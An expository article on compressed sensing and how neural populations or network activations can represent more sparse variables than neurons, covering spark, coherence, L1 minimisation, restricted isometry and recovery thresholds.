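# Compressed Sensing and Neural Codes with More Variables than Neurons

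## How can a few neurons carry many variables?

A neural code is the relation between the variables that a population of neurons represents and the activity of those neurons. The simplest code gives each variable its own neuron, so it can carry no more variables than there are neurons. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called this a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknown values. Its central result is that the measurements can determine every unknown value if nearly all of those values are zero. The same mathematics applies to neurons in brains and artificial networks, so a population can carry more variables than it has neurons, provided that only a few of the variables are active at once.

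A variable here is any quantity that a population of neurons carries, such as the amount of one odorant (a molecule with a smell) in the air. Researchers who study trained networks call variables features, and one example is the presence of a legal term in a sentence. Biologists still dispute how many odorants humans can perceive, but *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System* gives the most common figure as about 10,000, compared with about 500 types of receptor neuron. Mice have around 1,000 types and fruit flies around 50. But natural odours are sparse, meaning that a few molecular components dominate each one.

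### More unknowns than equations

The usual model of such a code is linear. Let N be the number of variables and M the number of neurons. The list s holds the N variable values and the list x holds the M activities. An encoding matrix A, with M rows and N columns, turns the values into the activity:

x = As

Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all the variables, with one row of A as the weights. Column j of A is the direction of variable j, an arrow in the M-dimensional space whose axes are the neurons. The activity of the whole population is the sum of these arrows, each scaled by the value of its variable. The model assumes linearity only in this map from variables to activity. The variables a network represents, called its features, are almost certainly nonlinear functions of its input, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

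If N exceeds M, the M equations are too few to determine the N unknowns, because some changes to the variables leave the activity exactly as it was. Each such change is a list d, not all zeros, with Ad = 0. Together with the zero list, these changes form the null space of A, which has at least N − M dimensions. For a linear code with 10,000 odorants and 500 receptor types, that is at least 9,500 dimensions. If s produces the activity x, then so does s plus any multiple of d, so infinitely many settings of the variables produce the same activity. A decoder, meaning any rule that estimates the variables from the activity, receives the same input for all these settings and must return the same answer, so identifying the true setting requires information beyond x.

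### Three variables on two neurons

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work through a case small enough to draw. Their variables are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1, and there are only two neurons to carry them. The three directions have length 1 and stand at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

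Writing out x = As gives the two activities:

x₁ = s₁ − s₂/2 − s₃/2 and x₂ = (√3/2)(s₂ − s₃)

The three arrows sum to zero, so raising all three variables by the same amount leaves the activity unchanged. No other change does this, because x₂ is zero only when s₂ and s₃ are equal, and x₁ is then zero only when s₁ equals them both. The null space is therefore the line of settings (t, t, t). The two neurons carry the differences among the three variables but lose their common level, so black, white and every grey between them give the activity (0, 0). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same geometry in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and conclude that no decoder can separate "all three equally active" from "none active". Colours away from grey also share activities. For example, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce (1/3, 0).

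Now suppose that at most one variable is active, with a positive value t. The activity lies along one of the three arrows and has length t, so anyone who knows the directions can tell which variable is active and how strongly. The dot product of the activity with each direction (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is t for the active variable and −t/2 for each of the others. Replacing the negative results with zero, as a standard component of artificial networks called the rectified linear unit (ReLU) does, then recovers the variables exactly for every positive t.

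If no value is negative and at most two are above zero, the activity determines all three values. Settings that produce the same activity differ only by the same amount added to all three values, so exactly one of them has zero as its smallest value. The dot-product mechanism still gets the case of two active variables wrong. For red and green at full strength, s = (1, 1, 0), it returns 1/2 for each, because each active variable lowers the other's reading by 1/2.

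A limit of two active variables is enough only if negative values are banned. Since a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, the settings (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activity. If variables can take either sign, a limit of one active variable still suffices, because no two of the arrows lie on the same line.

The two neurons cannot unambiguously represent colors that need all three primaries, such as white and salmon. If they encode salmon anyway, the shifting recipe returns dark red, and the error cannot be detected from their activity.

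### Sparsity, superposition and interference

"At most two active" is an example of sparsity as a hard limit, where no more than K of the N variables are ever nonzero. Sparsity can also be a probability, so that each variable is active with some small chance p. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat these separately, as a worst case and a random case. If each of 1,000 variables is independently active 1% of the time, 10 are active on average, but more than 10 are active about 40% of the time. A guarantee for every setting with at most 10 active variables wouldn't cover those cases. A code can also be reliable on nearly all random settings but fail on a few that the hard limit allows.

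A sparsity regime restricts how many variables may be active at once, and sometimes their signs or values too. The regime in the colour example was "nonnegative and at most two". An input distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. It contains more information than the chance p for each variable, because two rare variables might always appear together.

The word "sparsity" has several meanings. Elhage and colleagues use it for the probability that a feature is zero, so a sparsity of 0.9 means that the feature is nonzero with probability p = 0.1. Mathematicians often use it for the number of nonzero values, so a signal becomes more sparse as its sparsity falls, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues concede is an unfortunate choice of words. Neuroscientists often mean that few neurons fire, but the limit that matters for recovery is on the number of active variables.

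Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. The overlap is unavoidable, because a space of M dimensions has room for at most M mutually perpendicular directions. Interference is the resulting error in reading one variable while others are active. With directions of length 1, the dot product of the activity with direction aᵢ equals

sᵢ + (the sum over all other variables j of (aᵢ · aⱼ)sⱼ)

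The second term is the interference. It vanishes if the directions are perpendicular or if the other variables are all zero, so sparsity limits the interference from overlapping directions.

More neurons make the overlaps smaller. By the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result that Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite, the largest overlap (in absolute value) among N directions of length 1 in M dimensions is at least √((N − M)/(M(N − 1))). For three directions in a plane this comes to 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best available. For 10,000 directions in 500 dimensions the bound is only about 0.044. Actual arrangements may not reach the bound, but high-dimensional spaces have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, this number grows exponentially with M. One active variable then barely disturbs the reading of another, but many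 small disturbances can add up and become a problem.

### Recovering the values and changing the odds

Exact recovery means determining the true values of all the variables from the activity. Activity can carry information about the variables in the ordinary statistical sense without allowing exact recovery, because observing it only has to change the probabilities of their values. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features in a similar way. At their lowest level, some decoder that uses the activation predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores it. At the next level, a decoder from a stated class recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. That tolerance applies to an average over the input distribution, so even this level is weaker than exact recovery on every input.

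The three-colour code shows the difference between having information about a variable and recovering it. Suppose each variable is either on or off, and is on with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The eight settings produce seven possible activities, because only "all on" and "all off" give the same activity, (0, 0). Each of the other six activities identifies the setting exactly. Before the activity is observed, "all off" has probability 0.729 and "all on" has probability 0.001, so observing (0, 0) lowers the chance that red is on from 1 in 10 to 1 in 730. This is a lot of information about red, but red could still be on. If each variable is instead on half of the time, observing (0, 0) leaves the chance that red is on at one half, even though the neurons and the matrix are the same. If at most two variables could be on at once, the activity would always identify the setting,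 whatever the probabilities.

### Where the problem came from

In neuroscience, the problem grew out of the choice between local and distributed codes. Földiák explains in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that a local code has very few states but can hold any number of items at once, while a dense code, with many neurons active for each item, has a very large number of states but can hold only one item. Codes with few active neurons fall in between and can hold several. When neurons respond to many different things, two patterns active together blend into an ambiguous one. Psychologists call this the "superposition catastrophe", and *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) offers it as a reason why some cortical neurons are so selective. The same difficulty arises in the wiring between brain regions, because the axons connecting two regions are often far fewer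 than the neurons that encode the message within either one. Isely, Hillar and Sommer point out in *Deciphering subsampled data* (2010) that the receiving region therefore has to interpret a compressed signal without knowing how the sender sampled it. *Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) had already proposed that each cortical area unpacks such input into a sparse code, computes with it, and sends a compressed version on.

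Engineers arrived at the equation by studying how to measure signals. The classical sampling theorem guarantees perfect reconstruction of a signal whose highest frequency is less than half the sampling rate. Around 2004, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho proved that a signal known to be sparse needs far fewer samples, a result with applications in magnetic resonance imaging. Here x is the list of measurements and s is the list of coefficients that describe the signal, most of them zero. Engineers have an advantage over a brain region because they know A and can often choose it so that the recovery theorems apply.

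The problem also arises in machine learning, where some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues explained them with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This works because most features are rarely active. For instance, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. (In psychology, "superposition" instead names a problem, the superposition catastrophe.) They tested the hypothesis on small artificial models and noted its similarity to compressed sensing and to population codes in neuroscience. However, polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons that store two features in perpendicular directions, turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both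 neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap and no information is lost.

### What does the activity itself carry?

Elhage and colleagues observe that if features are not sparse enough for a code, one activation can be reconstructed in several ways. In the colour example, (1/3, 0) means dark red if at most two primaries may be active, but no particular colour if all three may be. One response is that the activity only narrowed the possibilities, and the assumption of sparsity supplied the rest. Another is that the activity does carry the information that the colour is dark red, given that salmon never occurs, and the assumption merely describes the world in which the code works. The question is whether an activation carries determinate information about its features by itself, or only relative to a sparsity regime and an input distribution. If it is relative, something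 must determine which regime and distribution count. A trained network has more than one candidate, since the inputs it receives in use may differ from those it was trained on.

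## When does sparsity make exact recovery possible?

In the colour code, the activity of the two neurons uniquely determines the setting if at most one variable is active, or at most two when no value can be negative. The same kind of argument, which uses the difference between two settings that produce the same activity, gives the limit for any encoding matrix.

### Two sparse settings and their difference

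Suppose two settings s and s′ are K-sparse, meaning each has at most K nonzero values, and produce the same activity, so As = As′. Let d = s − s′. Then Ad = 0, so d is in the null space of A. Since d is zero wherever s and s′ are both zero, it has at most 2K nonzero values, and Ad is a sum of at most 2K columns of A weighted by those values. Columns are linearly dependent if some weights, not all zero, make their weighted sum zero. If no 2K columns of A are linearly dependent, d must therefore be zero, so s = s′ and the activity determines which K-sparse setting produced it.

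Conversely, if some 2K columns of A are linearly dependent, no decoder can recover every K-sparse setting. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2004) shows this by splitting the dependency into two K-sparse settings. One uses the weights on K of the columns, and the other uses the weights on the remaining K with their signs reversed. The two settings differ but produce the same activity, so every decoder gets at least one of them wrong. Exact recovery of every K-sparse setting is therefore possible in principle if and only if no 2K columns of A are linearly dependent.

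Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the term spark for the smallest number of linearly dependent columns in a matrix. The condition is then that the spark exceeds 2K. In the colour code, any two arrows are independent but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3, which allows K = 1 for signed values. Requiring nonnegative values helps because the difference between two nonnegative K-sparse settings has at most K positive and at most K negative values. The colour code's null-space changes (t, t, t) have three values of the same sign, so they cannot be such differences even when K = 2.

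In M dimensions any M + 1 columns are dependent, so the spark is at most M + 1 and K can be at most M/2. A code for signed variables therefore needs at least two neurons for each variable that may be active. Most matrices reach this limit. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that if every weight in A is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, the spark is M + 1 with probability 1. A linear code with 500 neurons and such weights would then determine any setting with up to 250 active variables, whether the total number of variables, N, is 10,000 or 10 million.

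This result assumes exact activities and places no limit on the decoder's computation. The obvious decoder tries every set of K columns and checks whether some weighted sum of them gives the activity. With N = 1,000 and K = 10, that is about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Finding the sparsest setting and computing the spark are both NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case of either problem in polynomial time. The spark also counts only exact dependencies, so a matrix with a high spark may still have a few columns that are almost dependent. Two very different settings would then produce almost the same activity, and a small rounding error could make the decoder return the wrong one.

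### Coherence

Coherence is a cruder property of the matrix, but computing it takes only one dot product per pair of directions. The coherence μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different directions when every direction is scaled to length 1.

A low coherence forces a high spark. Suppose that p columns are dependent, and pick the column a₁ whose weight c₁ is largest in absolute value. The weighted sum of the p columns is zero, so its dot product with a₁ is zero as well. Column a₁ contributes c₁ to that dot product, and each of the other p − 1 columns contributes at most μ|c₁| in absolute value. The others can cancel c₁ only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the activity determines every K-sparse setting if

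K < (1 + 1/μ)/2

For the colour code μ is 1/2, so K must be less than 1.5. Here coherence gives the true limit of one active variable.

In larger codes, the coherence condition guarantees recovery for far fewer active variables than the spark allows. When N is much larger than M, the Welch bound prevents the coherence from being much below 1/√M, so the condition cannot guarantee recovery of more than about √M/2 active variables. For 10,000 directions in 500 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.044, which would guarantee recovery up to K = 11 if some arrangement reached it. If the directions are random, their largest overlap is about 0.25, which guarantees recovery only up to K = 2, although the spark of such a matrix allows 250.

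The coherence guarantee falls short because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all of them have the same sign. K overlaps of size 1/√M then add up to K/√M, which reaches 1 when K is √M. If the signs are mixed, the overlaps largely cancel and their total is nearer √(K/M), which stays small until K is a sizeable fraction of M. A better guarantee has to be based on groups of directions instead of pairs.

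### Finding the sparse setting

A usable decoder must also avoid searching through sets of columns. L1 minimization does this by choosing, among all settings consistent with the activity, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values instead of the one with the fewest nonzero values. This sum is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software can solve the problem as a linear program. In *Compressed Sensing*, Donoho mentions solved cases with 262,144 unknowns and 8,192 equations.

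The colour code shows why minimising the sum of absolute values works and why the more familiar least squares does not. Let red be fully active and the other two variables zero, so that the activity is (1, 0). The settings that produce this activity are (1 + t, t, t) for any number t. The sum of their absolute values is 1 + 3t when t is positive, 1 + |t| when t is between −1 and 0, and larger still when t is below −1. It is smallest at t = 0, the true setting. The sum of squares is 1 + 2t + 3t², which is smallest at t = −1/3, so least squares returns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with all three variables active.

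In the space of the three variables, the settings (1 + t, t, t) form a line through the point (1, 0, 0). The settings whose absolute values sum to at most r fill an octahedron with its corners on the axes. As r grows from zero, the octahedron first meets the line at r = 1, at the corner (1, 0, 0). The settings whose squares sum to at most r² fill a ball, which has no corners. It first meets the line at the line's closest point to the origin, which need not lie on an axis. In higher dimensions, the counterpart of the octahedron has corners, edges and low-dimensional faces made up of settings with few nonzero values, and first contact tends to happen there. Least squares is in effect a linear decoder that estimates each variable as a fixed weighted sum of the activities, and such a sum is rarely exactly zero.

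L1 minimization can still return the wrong answer. For red and green together, (1, 1, 0), it returns (0, 0, −1) because its absolute values sum to 1 instead of 2. If the program also forbids negative values, it returns the right answer.

Donoho's proof gives the exact requirement on the null space. Let s be zero outside a set J of K variables, and let d be any nonzero null-space change. Moving from s to s + d lowers the sum of absolute values inside J by at most the total size of d there, and raises the sum outside J by the full size of d there. If d always has less than half of its total size inside J, every such move raises the sum, so s is the only minimum. If some d has half or more of its size inside J, L1 minimization fails for some setting of the variables in J, because the part of d outside J, with its signs reversed, produces the same activity as the part inside and has a sum no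 larger. In the colour code, every change has one third of its size on each variable, so L1 minimization is guaranteed to recover one active variable but not two.

Uniqueness requires only that no null-space change is confined to 2K variables. L1 minimization also requires that no null-space change has half or more of its total size on K variables. Low coherence guarantees this too. The argument that bounded the spark also shows that one variable can hold at most a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total size of a null-space change, so K variables hold less than half if K < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is the same limit as for uniqueness. Bruckstein and colleagues prove the same guarantee for a greedy method that picks the direction that best matches the activity, refits, and repeats on whatever remains.

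Donoho's argument also covers settings that are only approximately sparse. Suppose the absolute values of all but the K largest variables in a setting sum to ε. If no null-space change has more than a quarter of its size on those K variables, the absolute errors of L1 minimization sum to at most 4ε.

### Random directions and restricted isometry

Candès and Tao replaced the test on pairs with one on groups. Write |s|² for the sum of the squared values of s. The restricted isometry constant δ_K is the smallest number for which

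(1 − δ_K)|s|² ≤ |As|² ≤ (1 + δ_K)|s|²

for every K-sparse setting s. If the directions were perpendicular, with length 1, the activity would have exactly the same length as the setting and δ_K would be zero. A small δ_K means that any K directions behave almost as if they were perpendicular, even though all N of them together are far from it. In the colour code δ₁ is 0, δ₂ is 1/2 and δ₃ is 1, because three equal variables produce no activity at all.

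If δ_2K is below 1, every nonzero 2K-sparse change in the variables changes the activity, so the activity determines every K-sparse setting. The activities produced by two different K-sparse settings are also at least √(1 − δ_2K) times as far apart as the settings themselves, whereas the spark condition guarantees only that the activities differ.

L1 minimization requires a somewhat stronger condition. Candès and Tao proved that it recovers every K-sparse setting if δ_K + δ_2K + δ_3K is below 1. The constants for larger groups limit how much a null-space change can concentrate in a few variables. If most of the change were in K variables, those variables would produce activity of nearly full length. The remaining values would have to cancel that activity, but they would be too small and too thinly spread.

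Random matrices satisfy the condition by a counting argument. Draw the weights of A from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/M, which makes each direction roughly of length 1, and fix one set of K columns. The squared length of the activity is a sum of M independent contributions, so it stays close to its average. More precisely, for settings on these columns, the ratio of the length of the activity to the length of the setting lies roughly between 1 − √(K/M) and 1 + √(K/M). The probability that it strays a further distance t beyond either end is at most about e^(−Mt²/2). The condition has to hold for every set of K columns, and there are at most (eN/K)^K such sets. The probability that any of them fails is thus at most about

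2(eN/K)^K · e^(−Mt²/2)

This is tiny once M is well above (2/t²)K log(eN/K), where log is the natural logarithm. For a fixed tolerance t, the number of neurons must therefore grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sets, which is about K log(N/K).

### How many neurons suffice

These arguments lead to the central theorem of compressed sensing. For some constant C, if M is at least C·K·log(N/K), a random Gaussian matrix almost certainly allows L1 minimization to recover every K-sparse setting exactly. The chance that the matrix fails to do so shrinks exponentially as M grows.

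Earlier theorems guaranteed exact recovery only for K up to order √M, which Donoho called "disappointingly small". He proved that K can be as large as a constant times M/log N, provided that N grows no faster than a fixed power of M. The survey *Compressive sensing* (2008) gives a sharper bound, with log(N/K) in place of log N.

The constant matters in practice, and the first proofs gave poor ones. Candès and Tao worked out explicit values for very large codes. With half as many neurons as variables, their proof guarantees recovery when at most 0.023% of the variables are active, or about two in 10,000. They called these bounds overly pessimistic. In simulations with N = 512 and N = 1,024, L1 minimization succeeded in all 100 random trials at each level of sparsity as long as fewer than about 17% of the variables were active. With M at three quarters of N, the figure was 34%, against a guaranteed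 0.036%. The simulations drew the active variables and their values at random, so they show what happens in typical cases, while the theorem covers the worst case.

### How many neurons are necessary

The logarithm is unavoidable for L1 minimization. This follows from a packing argument of the kind that *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1* (2010) brought to this problem.

Suppose that K is even and L1 minimization recovers every K-sparse setting. Consider settings with K/2 active variables, each equal to 2/K, so that the values sum to 1. We can choose at least (N/2K)^(K/4) of these settings such that any two share fewer than half of their active variables. The difference between any two chosen settings is K-sparse, and its absolute values sum to more than 1.

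Now measure the size of an activity by the smallest sum of absolute values that can produce it. This is a legitimate measure of length in the M-dimensional space of activities. The chosen settings produce activities of size at most 1. Since L1 minimization recovers their differences, no cheaper setting produces the same activity as a difference, and any two of the activities lie more than 1 apart. Put a ball of radius 1/2 around each activity. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 3/2, which has 3^M times the volume of each. There are thus at most 3^M of them, and so

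M ≥ K log(N/2K)/(4 log 3)

The lower bound, like the upper bound, grows as K log(N/K), but the two match only up to constants. For N = 10,000 and K = 10, the lower bound is 15 neurons, which is weaker than the 20 that uniqueness already requires. But it does show that, with K fixed, the number of neurons must keep rising as variables are added.

This is consistent with the uniqueness result, where 2K neurons were enough for any N, because the exhaustive decoder works with so few neurons only if it can use their activities with unlimited precision. For N = 10,000 and K = 10 there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible sets of active variables, so specifying one takes about 111 bits. Activities with unlimited precision can carry any number of bits, but if each is usable only to a fixed precision, the number of neurons has to grow with the number of bits.

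A related lower bound holds for every decoder that must also handle only approximately sparse settings. Suppose a setting d lies in the null space and its absolute values sum to at most R. Then d and −d both produce zero activity, so the decoder gives the same answer for both, and its error on one of them is at least the length of d. The best matrix makes the longest such d as short as possible, and approximation theorists call the resulting length a Gelfand width. Donoho used results by Kashin, Garnaev and Gluskin showing that this width is proportional to R√((1 + log(N/M))/M). Knowing the K largest values exactly would leave an error of at most about R/√K. Matching that error takes about K(1 + log(N/M)) neurons, whatever the decoder. Choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones would reduce the worst error by at most a factor of two.

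Donoho extended the lower bound to still sparser settings with a theorem by Carl that relates Gelfand widths to the number of small balls needed to cover a set. *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1* pointed out a gap in this step and proved the bound a different way. It also suggested that Carl's theorem might be false in the general case Donoho needed, but *Carl's inequality for quasi-Banach spaces* (2015) later proved the theorem for that case. The bound therefore has two independent proofs. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) notes that Gelfand widths also limit any decoder that keeps its error within a constant times K^(−1/2) times the sum of the absolute values left out by the best K-sparse approximation.

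### Some numbers

The table compares how many neurons several codes require. The third column gives the minimum for uniqueness with signed values. The fourth gives K log(N/K) without its constant, so it shows how the requirement grows but not how many neurons are enough. The last gives the smallest M at which the Welch bound would allow coherence to guarantee recovery of K active variables, if a suitable arrangement of directions existed.

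| Variables N | Active K | Uniqueness, 2K | K log(N/K), constant omitted | Coherence certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 46 | 266 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 349 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 | 115 | 361 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 461 | 7,985 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 921 | 38,093 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,303 | 9,976 |

The number of neurons a code needs depends much more on how many variables are active at once than on how many there are. Raising N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 with K at 10 multiplies K log(N/K) by only 2.5, while raising K from 10 to 100 with N at 10,000 multiplies it by nearly 7. With 1,000 of 10,000 variables active, the coherence certificate would require nearly as many neurons as variables, so superposition would save almost no neurons.

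### Every sparse setting, and no denser one

The only probabilities in these theorems concern the choice of the matrix. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candès and Tao, 2004) had shown that a random matrix very probably allows accurate recovery of any one given signal, but left open whether a single matrix could work for all signals. *Decoding by Linear Programming* showed that one matrix, once drawn, works for every K-sparse setting. This stronger result is more useful for a neural code, because a population of neurons has one set of directions and has to use it for everything it encodes.

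The guarantee therefore covers every choice of K variables and every combination of their values, however improbable, even if the variables never occur together. It still holds if the input distribution changes, as long as the settings remain K-sparse. But the code needs enough neurons for combinations that may never arise. Recovering most settings takes fewer neurons than recovering all of them.

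The theorems don't guarantee recovery for settings with more than K active variables, apart from their allowance for many tiny values. Some of these settings can still be recovered. In the colour code with signed values, L1 minimization correctly recovers (1, −1, 0), although two variables are active. But (2, 0, 1) produces the same activity, so L1 minimization incorrectly returns (1, −1, 0) for it too. Once K reaches half the spark, there are always two different K-sparse settings that produce the same activity, so no decoder can recover both.

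A decoder can't tell from the activity that the true setting was too dense, but it can calculate how dense the alternatives must be. If two different settings produce the same activity, their difference has at least as many nonzero values as the spark, so the two settings together have at least that many active variables. Suppose a decoder for a random code with 500 neurons, whose spark is 501, finds a setting with 10 active variables that reproduces the activity exactly. Then either that setting is the true one or the true one has at least 491 active variables. The decoder needs a restriction on how many variables can be active to decide between these two possibilities.

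## How do noise and the input distribution move the limit?

L1 minimization needs far fewer neurons to recover most K-sparse settings than to guarantee recovery of all of them. A decoder that uses more information about the input distribution can sometimes work with even fewer. Noise increases the number of neurons needed.

### The boundary for typical settings

Whether L1 minimization recovers a setting depends only on which variables are active and on their signs. In the colour code, settings with the same active variables and signs lie, after scaling, on the same corner, edge or face of the octahedron formed by all settings with a fixed sum of absolute values. The encoding matrix flattens the octahedron into the space of activities. If an edge ends up on the outside of the flattened shape, L1 minimization recovers every setting on that edge. If it ends up inside, L1 minimization fails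 for every setting on it, because other settings with a smaller sum of absolute values produce the same activities.

The flattened octahedron is a regular hexagon, with corners at the three arrows and their negatives. All six corners of the octahedron stay on the outside, so L1 minimization recovers any single active variable. Of the twelve edges, only the six that join a variable to the negative of another stay on the outside, so L1 minimization recovers two active variables with opposite signs and fails on two with the same sign. The limit that holds for all values of the variables is therefore one active variable, but with random signs L1 minimization recovers two active variables half of the time.

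Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, did this count for large codes with random Gaussian directions. With half as many neurons as variables, nearly all faces survive if K is below 0.3848M, or 19% of the variables, and all of them survive if K is below 0.0894M, or 4.5%. If no value can be negative, these limits rise to 28% and 6.7%. Candès and Tao's simulations, in which every trial succeeded up to about 17%, are consistent with the 19% limit. Recovery in typical settings succeeds below its threshold and fails above it, but the threshold for every setting is only a guarantee, and *Living on the edge* (2013) still listed its exact location as an open question.

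Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in a 2012 review of compressed sensing for neuroscientists, mapped the typical boundary by simulation, with N = 500 and 50 runs at each combination of M/N and K/N. Outside a narrow band around the predicted curve, the 50 runs at each combination either all succeeded or all failed. The review's worked example has N = 200, 20% of the variables active and M = 120. At 20% active, the boundary is about M/N = 0.51, or 102 neurons, so the example is 18 neurons above it, on the side where recovery succeeds.

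### Where the boundary comes from

Approximate message passing, a decoder, appears to have the same boundary as L1 minimization, and its steps explain where that boundary lies. The decoder reads each variable with a dot product, subtracts what its current estimates of the other variables contribute, and repeats. In each round, a reading equals the true value plus interference from the errors in all the other estimates. With many random directions and a small correction for reusing the same matrix, this interference behaves like Gaussian noise whose variance v is the total squared error of the estimates divided by M.

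The decoder then moves every reading towards zero by τ√v, for some chosen number τ, and sets it to zero if it would cross. An active variable with a large value ends up with an average squared error of v(1 + τ²), the noise plus the shift. An inactive variable contributes an error only when the noise exceeds the threshold. Let p be the share of variables that are active, K/N. The average squared error over all variables is then v times

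p(1 + τ²) + 2(1 − p)[(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − τφ(τ)]

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(−τ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below −τ. The interference in the next round is this average times N/M. If the expression is below M/N, the interference shrinks in every round and the estimates converge on the true values. The boundary is the smallest value that the expression takes for any τ.

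*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) gives this formula. Its match with Donoho and Tanner's curve was at first only numerical, and a later proof confirmed it. For nonnegative values the factor 2 disappears, because only positive noise can pass the threshold. The table applies both versions to a code with 10,000 variables. It also lists K + 1, the minimum for a decoder with unlimited computing time, which a later subsection explains.

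| Active K (of 10,000) | L1, signed values | L1, nonnegative values | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 84 | 11 |
| 100 | 610 | 520 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 3,290 | 2,650 | 1,001 |
| 2,000 | 5,110 | 4,100 | 2,001 |
| 4,000 | 7,500 | 6,150 | 4,001 |

When few variables are active, the best threshold is high, with τ² near 2 log(N/M), and the shift applied to the active variables accounts for nearly all the neurons needed. This gives Donoho and Tanner's formula for small K, M ≈ 2K log(N/M). Ganguli and Sompolinsky's review instead has M/N = p log(1/p), which *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) repeats. That formula lacks a factor of 2, since Wu and Verdú's version of the same limit is 2p log(1/p). For 10 active variables out of 10,000, the review's formula gives 69 neurons, at which L1 minimization would fail. Donoho and Tanner's gives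 94, and the full expression gives 95. Wu and Verdú's has the right constant but converges slowly, and gives 138. Donoho and Tanner's corresponding guarantee for every setting has a leading constant of 2e instead of 2, so in the sparse limit it takes about 2.7 times as many neurons.

The typical boundary doesn't depend on how large the active values are. Exact recovery stops abruptly there, but according to *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, the average error rises continuously from zero beyond it. A code with slightly too few neurons therefore returns values with only small errors.

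### Typical relative to which matrix?

Donoho and Tanner's result for the typical case assumes that the active variables and their signs are chosen at random, independently of the matrix. In the colour code, L1 minimization always succeeds if two active variables always have opposite signs and always fails if they always have the same sign, even though K is the same in both cases. There is no reason to expect a network that learns its directions from its inputs to satisfy the independence assumption, so its true limit could be on either side of the curve.

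The Gaussian assumption about the directions is less of a problem. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, ran millions of linear programs with many kinds of random matrix, some far from Gaussian. The boundary looked the same throughout, though statistical tests detected differences that shrank as the problems grew. They posed the question of exactly which matrices share the boundary as an open problem.

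*Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024) finds that restricting which variables may be active together changes the threshold for recovering every setting of the variables, but not the threshold for recovering typical settings. The threshold for typical settings depends on the fraction of faces that disappear, while the threshold for every setting depends on the absolute number, and therefore on how many faces there are to begin with.

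### What a decoder gains by knowing more

L1 minimization uses only the fact that the setting is sparse. A decoder with the same knowledge but unlimited time does much better. Suppose three neurons carry many variables, two of which are active. The directions of any two variables span a plane through the origin, and two such planes meet in a line. A different pair could produce the same activity only if that activity fell on such a line, which has probability zero if the active values have a continuous distribution. So three neurons almost always suffice for two active signed variables, while a guarantee for every setting requires four.

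In general, K + 1 neurons are enough to recover the variables by exhaustive search, as Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011) note in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing*. They also studied a decoder that assumes the active values are Gaussian and assigns probabilities to all settings consistent with the activity. They proved that, as N grows, the probability of the true setting goes to one whenever M/N exceeds p, whatever the true distribution of active values, provided that the model allows for zeros.

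Some knowledge does lower the limit. Knowing the sign moves the L1 boundary, as the table shows. *Statistical mechanics of compressed sensing* (2010) also reports a second transition, beyond which there are enough neurons to recover nonnegative signals without any optimization. In an example from Wu and Verdú, knowing the range of values helps less than knowing their proportions. Each variable lies between 0 and 1, and 90% of them are exactly 0 or exactly 1, in equal numbers. A decoder that looks for any solution within the range needs M/N of at least 0.55, while one that also checks the proportions of zeros and ones needs only 0.10.

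### Information dimension

Wu and Verdú found the limit for the best possible decoder when the variables are independent draws from one distribution. The limit is a quantity that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959, the information dimension. Round a variable X down to a grid with spacing 1/m and take the entropy H of the result, the average number of bits that it takes to specify it. The information dimension compares this with log m, the number of bits that locate a point among m equal steps:

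d(X) = limit, as m grows, of H(⌊mX⌋)/log m

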